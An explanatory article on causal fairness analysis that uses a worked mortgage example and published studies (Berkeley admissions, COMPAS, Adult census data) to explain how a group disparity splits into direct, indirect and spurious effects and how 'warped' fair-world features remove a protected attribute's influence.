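# Warped and partially warped features: separating direct, indirect and spurious discrimination with causal models

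## Causal graphs of discrimination

Causal fairness analysis studies how a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race on which a decision should not rest, still influences that decision. Researchers write down which things in a person's life cause which others, usually as a diagram of arrows, and then work out how much of the gap between two groups arises along each route. Most applications concern decisions that software makes or supports in lending, hiring, university admission and criminal justice. Some researchers also remove this influence by "warping" each affected feature, which means replacing it with an estimate of the value it would have had if the attribute had not influenced it. If they remove only some of the attribute's routes of influence on a feature, the result is a partially warped feature.

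*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Amina, a fictional mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its automated system estimates her probability of repayment at 0.3. Gender could have affected her application in more than one way. Social norms may have influenced her choice of career, and careers differ in pay. An employer may also have paid her less than a man in the same job. If both happened, her recorded income reflects the social norms and the unequal pay, while her recorded career reflects only the social norms.

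### Deleting the gender column

The obvious remedy is to delete gender from the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair under this rule so long as it doesn't explicitly use the protected attribute. The rule is simple and has some legal appeal. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022), the US doctrine of disparate treatment prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision process, so a bank with no gender column can at least claim to comply.

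But Amina's career and income are still in the data, and gender helped to determine both. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same example of indirect discrimination, a lending system that gives no weight to gender but relies on income, which is associated with gender. The paper also describes a real case from 2016, when Ingold and Spoer examined Amazon's same-day delivery in six US metropolitan areas and found that the neighbourhoods without the service tended to have a large black majority. In Boston, Amazon served all the areas surrounding Roxbury, where 59 percent of residents were black, but not Roxbury itself (it later extended the service to the whole metropolitan area). The company said that demographics had played no role in its choices, which may well be true, but ignoring demographics would not have prevented the pattern.

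Deleting a protected attribute also prevents anyone from checking the system for discrimination. A developer who never collected applicants' religion, for example, cannot find out whether the system disadvantages a religious group.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data can also make predictions less fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. An insurer who knows A can subtract it to recover U, which predicts accidents. If the insurer deletes A, only the sum is left, and using it introduces unfairness that wasn't there before,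 because members of the group are charged extra for their taste in cars.

This does not settle whether a lender may use income. Regoli and colleagues point out that EU, UK and US law can all allow features that put one group at a disadvantage but serve a legitimate purpose, and that there is little agreement on which features qualify. Debating this requires a way to say which influences run through which features.

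### The graph and its four roles

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow represents a direct causal influence of one variable on another, and the arrows never form a loop. For an applicant like Amina, arrows run from gender to career, from gender to income and from career to income. Gender, career and income each also have an arrow to the lender's score. The graph should also include age, which affects both income and the score.

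As Plečko and Bareinboim explain, an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. The strong assumptions are the arrows that the analyst leaves out, because each missing arrow rules out an influence. Leaving out an arrow from gender to age is easy to defend, but the example below also leaves out the arrow from age to career, a simplification that a labour economist might well dispute.

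Drawing every arrow is difficult in a data set with dozens of features. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only sorts the variables into four roles: the protected attribute, confounders, mediators, and the outcome, which is the decision or event in question. Confounders affect the outcome and are associated with the attribute without being caused by it. A dashed, double-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders marks this association. The attribute influences the mediators, which in turn influence the outcome.

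The examples in *Causal Fairness Analysis* include graduate admissions at Berkeley and the prediction of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. A tutorial of the same title (Bareinboim and Plecko, 2022) adds salaries in the US census.

| Role | Loan | Berkeley | Broward County | US census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute (A) | gender | gender | race | gender |
| Confounders (C) | age | none | age, gender | age, nationality |
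| Mediators (X1, X2) | career, income | department applied to | juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge | education, employment |
| Outcome (Y) | lender's score | admission | predicted reoffending | salary |

Notation and terminology vary between papers. The letters in the table follow *Privilege Scores*, while Plečko and Bareinboim write X for the attribute, Z for the confounders and W for the mediators. Bothmann and colleagues call age a confounder in their main simulation, although age is independent of gender there and so would be only a background feature under the definition above.

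Sorting the variables is a matter of judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, something the attribute does not cause, but in a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, a person's neighbourhood depends on race because housing was historically segregated. An analyst who wants to remove the effects of race would leave the address alone in the first case and have to correct it in the second, even if the records were identical.

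### The same example in numbers

A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each observed variable, giving its value from its direct causes and an individual noise term. The noise terms, written U, stand for influences on the person's results that are not in the graph. The model consists of the noise variables, the observed variables, the equations, and a probability distribution over the noise. Once a person's noise values are fixed, the equations determine the values of all her observed variables.

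Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men. Let C be age, on a scale that starts from some baseline, and suppose that men average one unit more of it than women. Gender does not cause that difference. Some common cause outside the graph does, and the example simply stipulates it. The remaining variables follow these equations:

| Variable | Equation | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Career | X1 = 2A + U1 | gender |
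| Income | X2 = 3A + 2·X1 + C + U2 | gender, career, age |
| Score | Y = 4A + X1 + X2 + 2C + UY | gender, career, income, age |

The units are arbitrary, with higher numbers meaning a better-paid kind of career, a higher income and a better score. The noise terms are independent of one another and of gender and age. Being a man adds two units to career. It also adds three units to income at any given career and age, which represents unequal pay for the same job.

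Unawareness leaves some of gender's influence in the score, because deleting the term 4A keeps X1 and X2, which both contain A. A lender who trains a model on past scores without the gender column may not even remove the 4A term. The remaining columns can be combined into X2 − 2·X1 − C, which equals 3A + U2 and so averages three units higher for men than for women. A model that fits the old scores as closely as it can will use this noisy substitute for gender, and so partly rebuild the term the lender meant to remove.

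A real lender would not know that the coefficients are 2 and 3. Analysts rarely observe the structural equations, and many sets of equations fit the same graph, including some that multiply variables rather than add them. Researchers therefore usually start from the graph, then estimate or assume the equations.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. It represents setting the variable from outside the system, as an experimenter does when she assigns treatments at random. For example, setting A to 1 for the whole population means replacing the equation for gender, A, with the value 1 and letting career, income and score follow from their equations.

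The men in the example earn on average eight units more than the women: three from the term 3A, four from two extra units of career, and one from age. If A is instead set to 1 for everyone and then to 0 for everyone, average income differs by seven. The unit from age disappears because no arrow leads from gender to age, so changing gender does not change age. A plain comparison of groups therefore mixes what gender causes with what is only associated with it. Dividing a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts starts from this distinction.

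### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual applies the same operation to one person. It is the value a variable would have taken for her had her gender been different. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Kusner and colleagues set out the calculation in three steps: inferring the noise (abduction), changing the attribute (action) and recomputing the variable (prediction).

One woman in the example population has C = 0, a career of 1 and an income of 5. The first step is to solve for her noise terms. Her gender is A = 0, so the career equation is 1 = 2·0 + U1, which gives U1 = 1. The income equation is 5 = 3·0 + 2·1 + 0 + U2, which gives U2 = 3. The second step sets A to 1 and leaves her noise terms and age unchanged. The third step recalculates her career as X1 = 2·1 + 1 = 3, so if she had been a man, her career would have been 3 instead of 1.

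She did one unit better than her gender alone would predict (U1 = 1), and she keeps that unit in the counterfactual, so she does not receive the average man's career. Looking up a man whose file resembles hers would also give a different answer, because a man with a career of 1 has U1 = −1, which makes him rather different from her in the model.

The noise could be calculated exactly because each equation adds it on and the woman's records are complete. Often the first step gives only a range of possible values. In Plečko and Bareinboim's stylised model of Berkeley, each applicant has a noise value spread evenly between 0 and 1. A woman applies to a science department if hers is below 0.5, and a man if his is below 0.7. A woman who applied to the arts and humanities must therefore have a noise value of at least 0.5, and nothing in her record narrows it further. As a man, she would have chosen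 science if that value is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is two fifths of the remaining range. So the counterfactual gives her a 40 percent chance of applying to science, and more data on other applicants would not turn that into a yes or a no.

The first woman's income is harder in another way. Gender affects it both directly, through unequal pay, and indirectly, through her career, and one may want to remove both effects or only one. The standard fairness model can't separate them because it groups career and income together as mediators and doesn't specify the arrows between them. The finer graph can, because it includes an arrow from career to income.

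The terms for such corrections are recent. "Warped" comes from *What Is Fairness?*, which Ludwig Bothmann, Kristina Peters and Bernd Bischl posted as a preprint in 2022, revised over the following years and published in 2025. The published version describes a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no causal effects, and calls an approximation of that world built from real data a "warped world". "Partially warped" first appeared in February 2025, in an appendix to *Privilege Scores* by Bothmann and colleagues, who needed a term for an income that gender affects both directly and through the choice of career.

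## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

In the loan example, men score on average 16 points higher than women. This plain difference in average outcome between two groups is the observed disparity, which the causal fairness literature calls total variation, or TV:

TV = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "among people with", so the formula subtracts women's average score from men's. For a yes-or-no outcome such as admission, the average is the share of applicants who get in. You can calculate the disparity from the scores and genders alone, without a causal graph. But the 16 points combine points the lender gives men for being men, points for careers and incomes that gender helped to determine, and points for being older. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, defined a separate effect for each of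 these.

### The three effects

W stands for career and income together. Y(0) is the score a person would have had as a woman, and Y(1) is the score they would have had as a man. W(0) and W(1) are the corresponding careers and incomes. The definitions also use a mixed case, Y(1, W(0)), which is the person's score if the lender treated them as a man but they had the career and income they would have had as a woman. This is a nested counterfactual, because gender takes one value in the score equation and another in the equations for career and income.

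The woman from the earlier example has a career of 1 and an income of 5. If her noise term UY is 0, her score is 6. If the lender treated her as a man but her career and income stayed the same, she would score 10. If the lender treated her as a woman but she had the career (3) and income (12) she would have had as a man, she would score 15.

The direct effect changes only the lender's treatment:

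DE(0→1) = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = a] − E[Y(0) | A = a]

The indirect effect changes only career and income:

IE(0→1) = E[Y(0, W(1)) | A = a] − E[Y(0) | A = a]

Both averages in each formula cover the same people, either all the women (a = 0) or all the men (a = 1). In the loan example, averaging over either group gives a direct effect of four points and an indirect effect of nine.

The spurious effect compares different people under the same gender:

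SE(0→1) = E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

The spurious effect is the gap that would remain between the men and the women if all of them had been women. In the example, the men would still be one unit older. A unit of age adds two points to the score directly and one more through income, so the spurious effect is three points. Regoli and colleagues note that spurious effects arise causally before the attribute, while direct and indirect effects arise after it.

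A spurious disparity can still be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim's example is redlining, in which banks or insurers refuse to serve certain areas, and those areas differ in their racial make-up. The company may never look at race, and the analyst's graph may not include race as a cause of where people live, but the refusals still mostly affect one group.

Separating the effects is useful in law. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with the US ban on disparate treatment. A second doctrine, disparate impact, covers practices that look neutral but harm one group. An employer may defend a feature under this doctrine as a business necessity, and the court needs to know how much of the gap runs through that feature.

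### The causal explanation formula

In a longer technical report with the same title, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) prove a formula that relates the disparity to the three effects. The proof goes from the women's average score to the men's in steps. Suppose the noise terms average zero and women's average age is zero on the chosen scale. Then women's average score is also zero.

| People averaged over | Lender treats them as | Career and income as for | Average score |
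|---|---|---|---|
| women | women | women | 0 |
| women | men | women | 4 |
| women | men | men | 13 |
| men | men | men | 16 |

The steps are 4, 9 and 3, which are the direct, indirect and spurious parts. In Zhang and Bareinboim's notation, adapted to the example, the formula is:

TV = DE(0→1 | women) − IE(1→0 | women) − SE(1→0)

The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because it measures them in the reverse direction, from man to woman. When the average rises from 4 to 13, the lender is already treating the women as men, but IE(0→1) is defined with the lender treating them as women throughout. The formula therefore uses IE(1→0), which describes the same step backwards, starting from 13, replacing the men's careers and incomes with women's, and arriving at 4. Its value is −9, so subtracting it gives the rise of 9. The spurious effect, also measured in reverse, is 13 − 16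 = −3, and the formula gives 4 − (−9) − (−3) = 16.

Zhang and Bareinboim also show that in a linear model, where each equation adds up multiples of its inputs, reversing an effect only changes its sign. The disparity is then the sum of its three parts, 16 = 4 + 9 + 3.

Without linearity, the direction of the change matters. Suppose a lender gives one point to men in well-paid careers and nothing to anyone else, and all the men but none of the women have such careers. The disparity is then one point. A woman would gain nothing if the lender treated her as a man, because she lacks the career, or if she had the career but the lender still treated her as a woman. So the direct effect DE(0→1) and the indirect effect IE(0→1) are both zero and don't add up to the disparity. The reverse indirect effect is −1, because a man who loses his well-paid career loses the point. The formula above therefore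 gives the right total and assigns the whole point to the indirect part.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove a second version of the formula, in which the lender's treatment changes last:

TV = SE(0→1) + IE(0→1 | men) − DE(1→0 | men)

For the same lender, this version assigns the whole point to the direct part. Both answers are valid, because the point depends on gender and career jointly and the order of the steps determines which of them it is attributed to. Anyone who reports that a certain share of a disparity is "direct" should therefore also report the order, unless the model is close to linear.

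### Paths inside the indirect effect

The indirect effect covers everything that passes through a mediator. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* criticises it on this ground, as the 2020 survey finds that it cannot separate fair from unfair influences. Someone might accept that men and women choose different careers and still object to unequal pay within a career. The nine indirect points in the loan example contain both:

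| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| gender → career → score | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| gender → income → score | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| gender → career → income → score | 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 |

Each calculation multiplies the coefficients along the path. For instance, gender adds two units to career, each unit of career adds two to income, and each unit of income adds one to the score.

A path-specific effect is the effect of the protected attribute on the outcome along a chosen set of causal paths. If the attribute is gender, the effect is the score with gender set to "man" along the chosen paths and "woman" along all the others, minus the score with "woman" everywhere. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), the idea goes back to Judea Pearl in 2001, and Silvia Chiappa used it in 2019 to measure potentially discriminatory influences.

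The calculation for the four-point path departs far from any real situation because it gives one person two careers at once. The income equation uses the career she would have had as a man, while the score equation uses the career she would have had as a woman. This is easy to compute in the example because the equations are known.

Path-specific effects allow finer judgements than the three-way split. A critic who objects to unequal pay and to the lender's preference for men, but accepts the effects of career choice, would count 3 + 4 = 7 of the 16 points as unfair. A critic who also objects to the social norms behind career choice would count 13. Some training methods use the definition of path-specific effects to build predictors that avoid only the chosen paths.

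### Effects that cancel

Many common fairness measures combine several of these effects in one number. The observed disparity combines all three. The total effect combines the direct and indirect effects. It is the difference in average outcome between setting everyone to "man" and setting everyone to "woman", which is 13 points in the loan example.

Plečko and Bareinboim use the Berkeley admissions data to show that the same disparity can have different causes. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In the stylised model described earlier, men apply to science departments more often than women (70 against 50 percent). Those departments admit 80 percent of applicants, while arts and humanities admit 10 percent. Gender plays no part in the admission decision. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, all of it indirect. In a rival model, department makes no difference and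 the university adds 14 points to a man's chances, so the gap is the same size but entirely direct. Both models have the same graph, with department as the only mediator and no confounders.

The coefficients here are illustrative but reproduce the real gap. Data on departments would easily distinguish the two models, because men do better within each department only in the rival model. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that if the gap is entirely indirect, the university itself may not have discriminated, but society may still be to blame for the incentives that steer women away from some departments.

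The total effect has a similar weakness. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a case in which direct discrimination and an opposite indirect effect cancel, so the total effect is zero. The decision also satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different.

The loan example produces such a case if the lender's term 4A becomes −9A. Being a man still adds nine points through career and income, but the lender now takes nine points away, so everyone's score is what it would have been under the other gender. Yet a man gets nine points less than a woman of the same age with the same career and income, which is a clear case of different treatment. The observed disparity is just the three spurious points. With −12A, it would be zero, even though the direct, indirect and spurious effects would all be nonzero.

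One could also describe the −9A as compensation for the women's worse careers and pay. Zhang and Bareinboim apply their formula to this kind of policy, which US courts require to be "narrowly tailored". They propose a numerical reading of that phrase for cases where only the direct effect can change. Under this reading, the preference may offset the indirect and spurious parts of the gap but not exceed them. In the example those parts come to 12 points, so a preference of 9 points for women would qualify, but one of 15 would not, because women would then come out ahead. This test covers only the size of the preference, so a court that forbids any use of gender would reject both.

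Direct and indirect effects can also cancel when they have the same sign. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, with 5,000 samples, the observed disparity was 0.009 and the total effect −0.006, both practically zero, but the direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect −0.80. Changing only the direct influence of the attribute lowered the probability of a positive decision by about 80 percentage points, and so did changing only the mediators. Changing both together left the probability almost unchanged, so an auditor who looked only at the gap between the groups would have missed both effects.

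The opposite error is possible too. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else, in a society where education reduces religious participation. As a result, the company hires no believers. The observed disparity is as large as it can be, but the total effect is close to zero because religion has no influence on hiring. Of the effects they compare, only the spurious one accounts for the disparity. Whether the company has done anything wrong depends on whether it may select for education, which can't be determined from the calculation.

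Averaging over different people can also hide an effect. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are younger, so the direct effect averaged over the whole population is zero. More than half of the women are younger, so the effect averaged over women alone is not zero. Zhang and Bareinboim's definitions have the advantage of averaging over one group at a time, although a group's average can still hide opposite effects within it.

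### Estimating the effects from data

So far the equations were known. An analyst with real data has only the records and a graph, and the effects involve people's scores under a gender they don't have. Zhang and Bareinboim show that under the standard fairness model one can calculate all three effects from ordinary averages and proportions:

DE(0→1 | a) = Σ (E[Y | 1, w, c] − E[Y | 0, w, c]) · P(w | 0, c) · P(c | a)

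IE(0→1 | a) = Σ E[Y | 0, w, c] · (P(w | 1, c) − P(w | 0, c)) · P(c | a)

SE(0→1) = Σ E[Y | 0, w, c] · P(w | 0, c) · (P(c | 1) − P(c | 0))

The sums run over all combinations of mediator values w and confounder values c, and the 0 or 1 after a bar is the person's recorded gender. The direct effect is the difference between the average scores of men and women with the same career, income and age, averaged using the careers and incomes that women of each age have. The indirect effect keeps the lender's scores for women but changes the mix of careers and incomes at each age from women's to men's. For the spurious effect, only the mix of ages changes.

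In a linear model like the loan example, three regressions are enough to split the disparity. The first predicts the score from gender alone, and the coefficient on gender is 16. Adding age reduces it to 13, and adding career and income as well reduces it to 4. The drop of 3 is the spurious part, the drop of 9 is the indirect part, and the remaining 4 is the direct part.

The formulas are valid only if the analyst has put each variable in the right role and no unrecorded common cause links the groups of variables in the model, except that one may link the attribute and the recorded confounders. Family wealth could violate this condition if it affected both career and score and the lender had no record of it. The data may then determine the effects only within a range, and *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds for them.

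The data must also contain people to compare. If no woman in the records has a certain combination of career, income and age, the analyst can only guess the average score of such women. Each added variable makes this problem worse because it divides the records into smaller groups.

### Splitting the spurious part by confounder

When there are several confounders, an analyst may want to know which of them matters. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, give a method. They start from a slightly different quantity, the experimental spurious effect, which is the average outcome among people who actually belong to a group minus the average outcome if everyone were set to that group:

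Exp-SE(a) = E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)]

The total effect plus this quantity for men, minus this quantity for women, again gives the observed disparity.

Learning that someone is a man changes what one should expect about all of his confounders, such as his age and nationality. Plecko and Bareinboim divide the resulting spurious effect among the confounders one at a time. They update the distribution of some confounders to reflect this information and keep the others at their distribution in the whole population. Each time they move a confounder into the second group, part of the spurious effect disappears, and they attribute that part to that confounder.

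One of their examples has two confounders, C1 and C2, each either 0 or 1. C1 is 1 for half the population and makes C2 more likely to be 1. Both make membership of group A = 1 more likely, and the outcome is A + C1 + C2. If everyone were set to A = 1, the average outcome would be 2. Among people actually in that group, the average is 2.24, because C1 and C2 are more often 1 there than in the whole population. Holding C1 at its population distribution reduces the average to about 2.10, and holding C2 as well reduces it to 2. So C1 accounts for about 0.14 of the spurious effect and C2 for about 0.10.

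Plecko and Bareinboim prove that one can estimate the stages from data if the confounders enter in causal order, with causes before their effects. If C2 entered before C1 in this example, the data would no longer determine the split.

They apply the method to COMPAS, the software used to predict reoffending in Broward County. Non-white defendants there were nine percentage points more likely than white defendants to be classed as high risk. The graph is the one tabulated earlier, with sex and age as confounders. For white defendants, the experimental spurious effect is −0.026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.004. This means the share classed as high risk is 2.6 points lower among white defendants than it would be if everyone in the data were set to white. Age accounts for 2.2 of these points and sex for 0.4.

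This lower rate among white defendants, which comes mostly from age, widens the nine-point gap but explains only part of it. A full split would also need the corresponding figure for non-white defendants and the total effect of race, including any part that runs through criminal records.

### Two graphs for the same incomes

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a program whose results depend heavily on the graph the user specifies. The user uploads a data set and names the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind then computes the effects, averaged over the whole population, with formulas like those above, and a language model writes a report on the results.

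They tested it on a revised version of the Adult data, a widely used set of US census records, with gender as the protected attribute and an income of no more than $50,000 a year as the outcome. In their first analysis, education was the only confounder, and weekly working hours, grouped in bands of 20, were the only mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were direct.

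"Direct" here means only that the influence did not pass through working hours. The graph omits occupation, so any effect of gender on income through the choice of occupation counts as direct, along with unequal pay for the same work. The role of education is also open to dispute. The graph treats it as a confounder, so income differences linked to education contribute to the spurious part. Bareinboim and Plecko's tutorial treats education as a mediator in its own census example, which would place the same differences in the indirect part.

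In a second analysis of the same data, Berarducci and colleagues used "relationship" (a person's position in the household) and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. The result was almost the reverse:

| Part of the disparity | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observed disparity | about 0.19 | 0.174 |
| Direct | about 0.16 | −0.005 |
| Indirect | small, positive | 0.010 |
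| Spurious | small, positive | 0.168 |

The spurious part now makes up 97 percent of the disparity, and nearly all of it comes from relationship. Occupation accounts for about three times as much of the small indirect part as working hours do. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that the total effect shows no substantial discrimination, and speculate that the gap is mainly an artefact of confounding by relationship.

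That conclusion is hard to accept. In the original Adult data, the categories of relationship include "husband" and "wife", so for many people the variable encodes their gender. Treating it as a confounder assumes that gender does not influence whether a person is a husband or a wife. It also requires comparing men with women in the same category, although there are almost no female husbands or male wives. The program still returns a number because it adds one artificial count to every possible value of every variable when it estimates probabilities. This smoothing may also explain why the observed disparity changed from 19 to 17 points between the analyses, although a plain difference between two groups should not depend on the graph.

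The split between occupation and working hours also needs care. When one mediator influences another, part of the effect passes through both, like the four points in the loan example that run from career to income to score. A split by mediator has to assign those points to one mediator or the other. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order of the mediators doesn't affect the split if the model is linear and the mediators are independent given the attribute and the confounders. Career and income in the loan example are not independent in this sense, because career influences income.

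For race, the same paper moves the relationship variable to the mediators, alongside working hours and occupation, and uses age and native country as confounders. It compares each of two groups it treats as protected, African-American and Indigenous people, with each of three others. Across these six pairs, the total effect on the income outcome ranges from −0.126 to 0.095. The positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so the plain average of 0.006 would make race seem hardly to matter.

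## The fair world, and which effects it removes

The 16-point gap in the loan example consists of four direct, nine indirect and three spurious points, but this split does not determine which of them are unfair or what the corrected data should look like. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl answer this by imagining a world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features, and measuring each person's merit in that world.

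### From equal treatment to a fair world

The argument starts with Aristotle, who held that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. This rule can't be applied until someone specifies in what respect people have to be equal. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl answer that this depends on the task, since two people may be equal as borrowers but not as violinists. They call the relevant quality task-specific merit, which for a loan is the probability that the applicant will repay.

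In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) write the rule as t = s(m). The treatment t that a person receives depends only on her merit m, through a function s that is the same for everyone. Choosing s is a value judgement. For example, a bank might approve everyone whose merit exceeds a threshold, or charge less interest as merit rises.

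A bank can't observe an applicant's probability of repayment, so it uses a model to estimate that probability. If the estimate is too high for one applicant and too low for another with the same true probability, the bank treats equals unequally. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker call this descriptively unfair treatment. It can happen without any protected attribute, and the remedy is a more accurate model.

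An accurate model can still treat people in a normatively unfair way. Suppose the bank's model correctly gives Amina a 0.3 probability of repayment, partly because gender affected her career and her pay. Social norms and many laws forbid differentiating between people by gender. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, infer that two people count as equal if they differ only in their association with a protected group. So Amina should get the same treatment as a man who differs from her only through the effects of gender, even though his records look better. The comparison depends on what their merit would be in a world where gender had no causal effect on repayment, called the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world.

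This gives three probabilities, which Bothmann and colleagues define in *Privilege Scores*:

| Symbol | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π | P(Y = 1) | a person's probability of the outcome in the real world |
| ψ | P(Y_F = 1) | the same person's probability in the fair world |
| φ | P(Ỹ = 1) | the same person's probability in the warped world |

Merit is π when no protected attribute plays a part and ψ when one does. Nobody can collect data from the fair world, so analysts estimate φ from warped data and use it in place of ψ. For Amina, the bank's model estimates π at 0.3, while a model trained on warped data estimates φ at 0.97.

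The outcome itself differs between the worlds. Y_F is whether Amina would repay in the fair world, where she would have had a fair income, but she has to repay the actual loan out of her actual income. A bank that lends according to ψ therefore accepts losses that a bank lending according to π would avoid. This is deliberate, because the fair world is a tool for what Wachter and colleagues called "bias-transforming" methods in 2021, which try to undo historical inequality. They distinguished these from "bias-preserving" methods, which take the status quo as neutral and only balance a model's errors between groups.

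### What stays in the fair world

We can build a fair world for the loan example by replacing A with 1 in the equations for career, income and score. Everyone then gets a man's career prospects, a man's pay and a man's treatment by the lender, but keeps their own gender, age and noise terms. The woman whose career was 1, income 5 and score 6 now has a career of 3, an income of 12 and a score of 19. The women's average score rises from 0 to 13, and the men's stays at 16.

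The three points that remain are the spurious part of the gap, which comes from age. Leininger and colleagues show that in the fair world the outcome is statistically independent of the protected attribute, but this result depends on their assumption that nothing in the graph influences the attribute or shares a cause with it. That assumption rules out spurious effects. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a model that removes the attribute's effects without requiring the user to supply a causal graph, makes the same assumption. The paper suggests that later versions could drop it and so distinguish spurious effects that the law permits from direct and indirect ones.

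For redlining, the result depends on how the analyst classifies neighbourhood. If the analyst treats it as a confounder, the fair world keeps the real neighbourhoods, and a lender that refuses to serve some of them still mostly turns away one group. If the analyst treats it as influenced by race, the fair world removes that disadvantage.

### Choosing the reference group

Setting A to 1 in every equation was a choice. Setting it to 0 would remove the effects of gender just as completely, and so would any value in between:

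| World | Women's average score | Men's average score | Score of the woman above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Fair world, men as reference group | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Fair world, women as reference group | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Fair world, halfway between | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The gap is three points in each of the fair worlds, and each person has the same rank in all of them. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker regard such worlds as equally valid, because each removes the effect of gender. The definition of the fair world specifies only which arrows to delete, and several sets of equations fit the remaining graph.

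The researchers used 1,000 simulated sets of credit applicants to test which gender's distributions should serve as the target. Gender and age influenced the amount of credit and the applicant's savings, and all four influenced credit risk. Women made up 31 percent of the applicants. The researchers moved the women's values to the men's distributions, then did the reverse. The ranking of applicants hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the two versions, but the general level of the predictions shifted for everyone. They recommend adjusting the smaller group towards the larger one, because the larger group provides more data for estimating the target distributions.

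That advice is sensible for estimation, but it does not show that the larger group's distribution is the fairer standard. The choice of reference group can also change how many applicants succeed. If the lender in the example approves every score of at least 10, the average man and the average woman both get loans when men are the reference group, and neither does when women are. The choice would not matter in this way to a lender with a fixed number of loans, which needs only the ranking.

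Neither baseline is a forecast of what would happen if discrimination ended. If employers stopped underpaying women, men's pay might change too, but the equations in the example describe each person separately and leave out any effect of one person's pay on another's.

### Changing the person or changing the world

Counterfactual fairness, as defined by Kusner and colleagues, also relies on an imagined world, and people easily confuse it with the fair world. Its condition is:

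P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same person would have received if their attribute had been a′ instead of a. The features X and the attribute A after the bar are the person's actual values. The condition requires the prediction to have the same distribution under a and a′.

Applying it to Amina means imagining her as a man in a society with the same causal relations, so discrimination continues and she now benefits from it. The fair world keeps her a woman but changes the causal relations so that gender no longer affects anyone's career, pay or repayment.

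Counterfactual fairness and the fair-world approach can produce the same numbers but use them differently. With men as the reference group, the woman in the loan example has the same career and income in her fair world that she would have had as a man. Counterfactual fairness is a condition on the model, and a bank could satisfy it by giving every applicant the same score. Bothmann and his co-authors expect the real and fair-world predictions to differ wherever the attribute has helped or harmed someone, and don't require them to match. They propose basing the decision on the fair-world prediction.

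Both approaches miss effects that cancel. In the variant where the lender's term is −9A instead of 4A, for example, the woman's fair-world score is 6 whichever group is the reference, the same as her real score. Finding the lender's unequal treatment requires removing the effects separately.

### Which effects to remove

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker remove all direct and indirect effects. They argue that this fits the many laws that prohibit discrimination based on a protected attribute, such as the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, and that the path an effect takes through the graph is therefore irrelevant.

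Other researchers want to keep some paths. In 2017 Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the term "resolving variable" for a feature that the protected attribute influences in a way one accepts as non-discriminatory. An applicant's choice of department at Berkeley might be one. They accept any path that passes through a resolving variable and call an influence along any other path unresolved discrimination. In the loan example, the result depends heavily on which features one accepts:

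| Resolving variables | Points to remove | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 3 |
| career | 7 | 9 |
| income | 6 | 10 |
| career and income | 4 | 12 |

With no resolving variables, the result is the fair world. With both, only the lender's own preference for men goes.

A path can also pass through one feature that people accept and another that they don't. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates language models that screen job applications, sorts mediators into those that serve a business necessity and those that amount to redlining. It counts a path as permissible only if it avoids all redlining features. The path from gender to career to income to score accounts for four points, a quarter of the gap. If one accepts career but not income, this path is acceptable under the rule of Kilbertus and colleagues because it runs through career, but not under the *PopResume* rule, because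 it also runs through income.

In the example, a better-paid career raises income equally for women and men, which favours the more lenient rule. But some careers may pay badly because mostly women work in them. Then the link between career and income is a product of discrimination, and accepting the whole path would preserve that discrimination.

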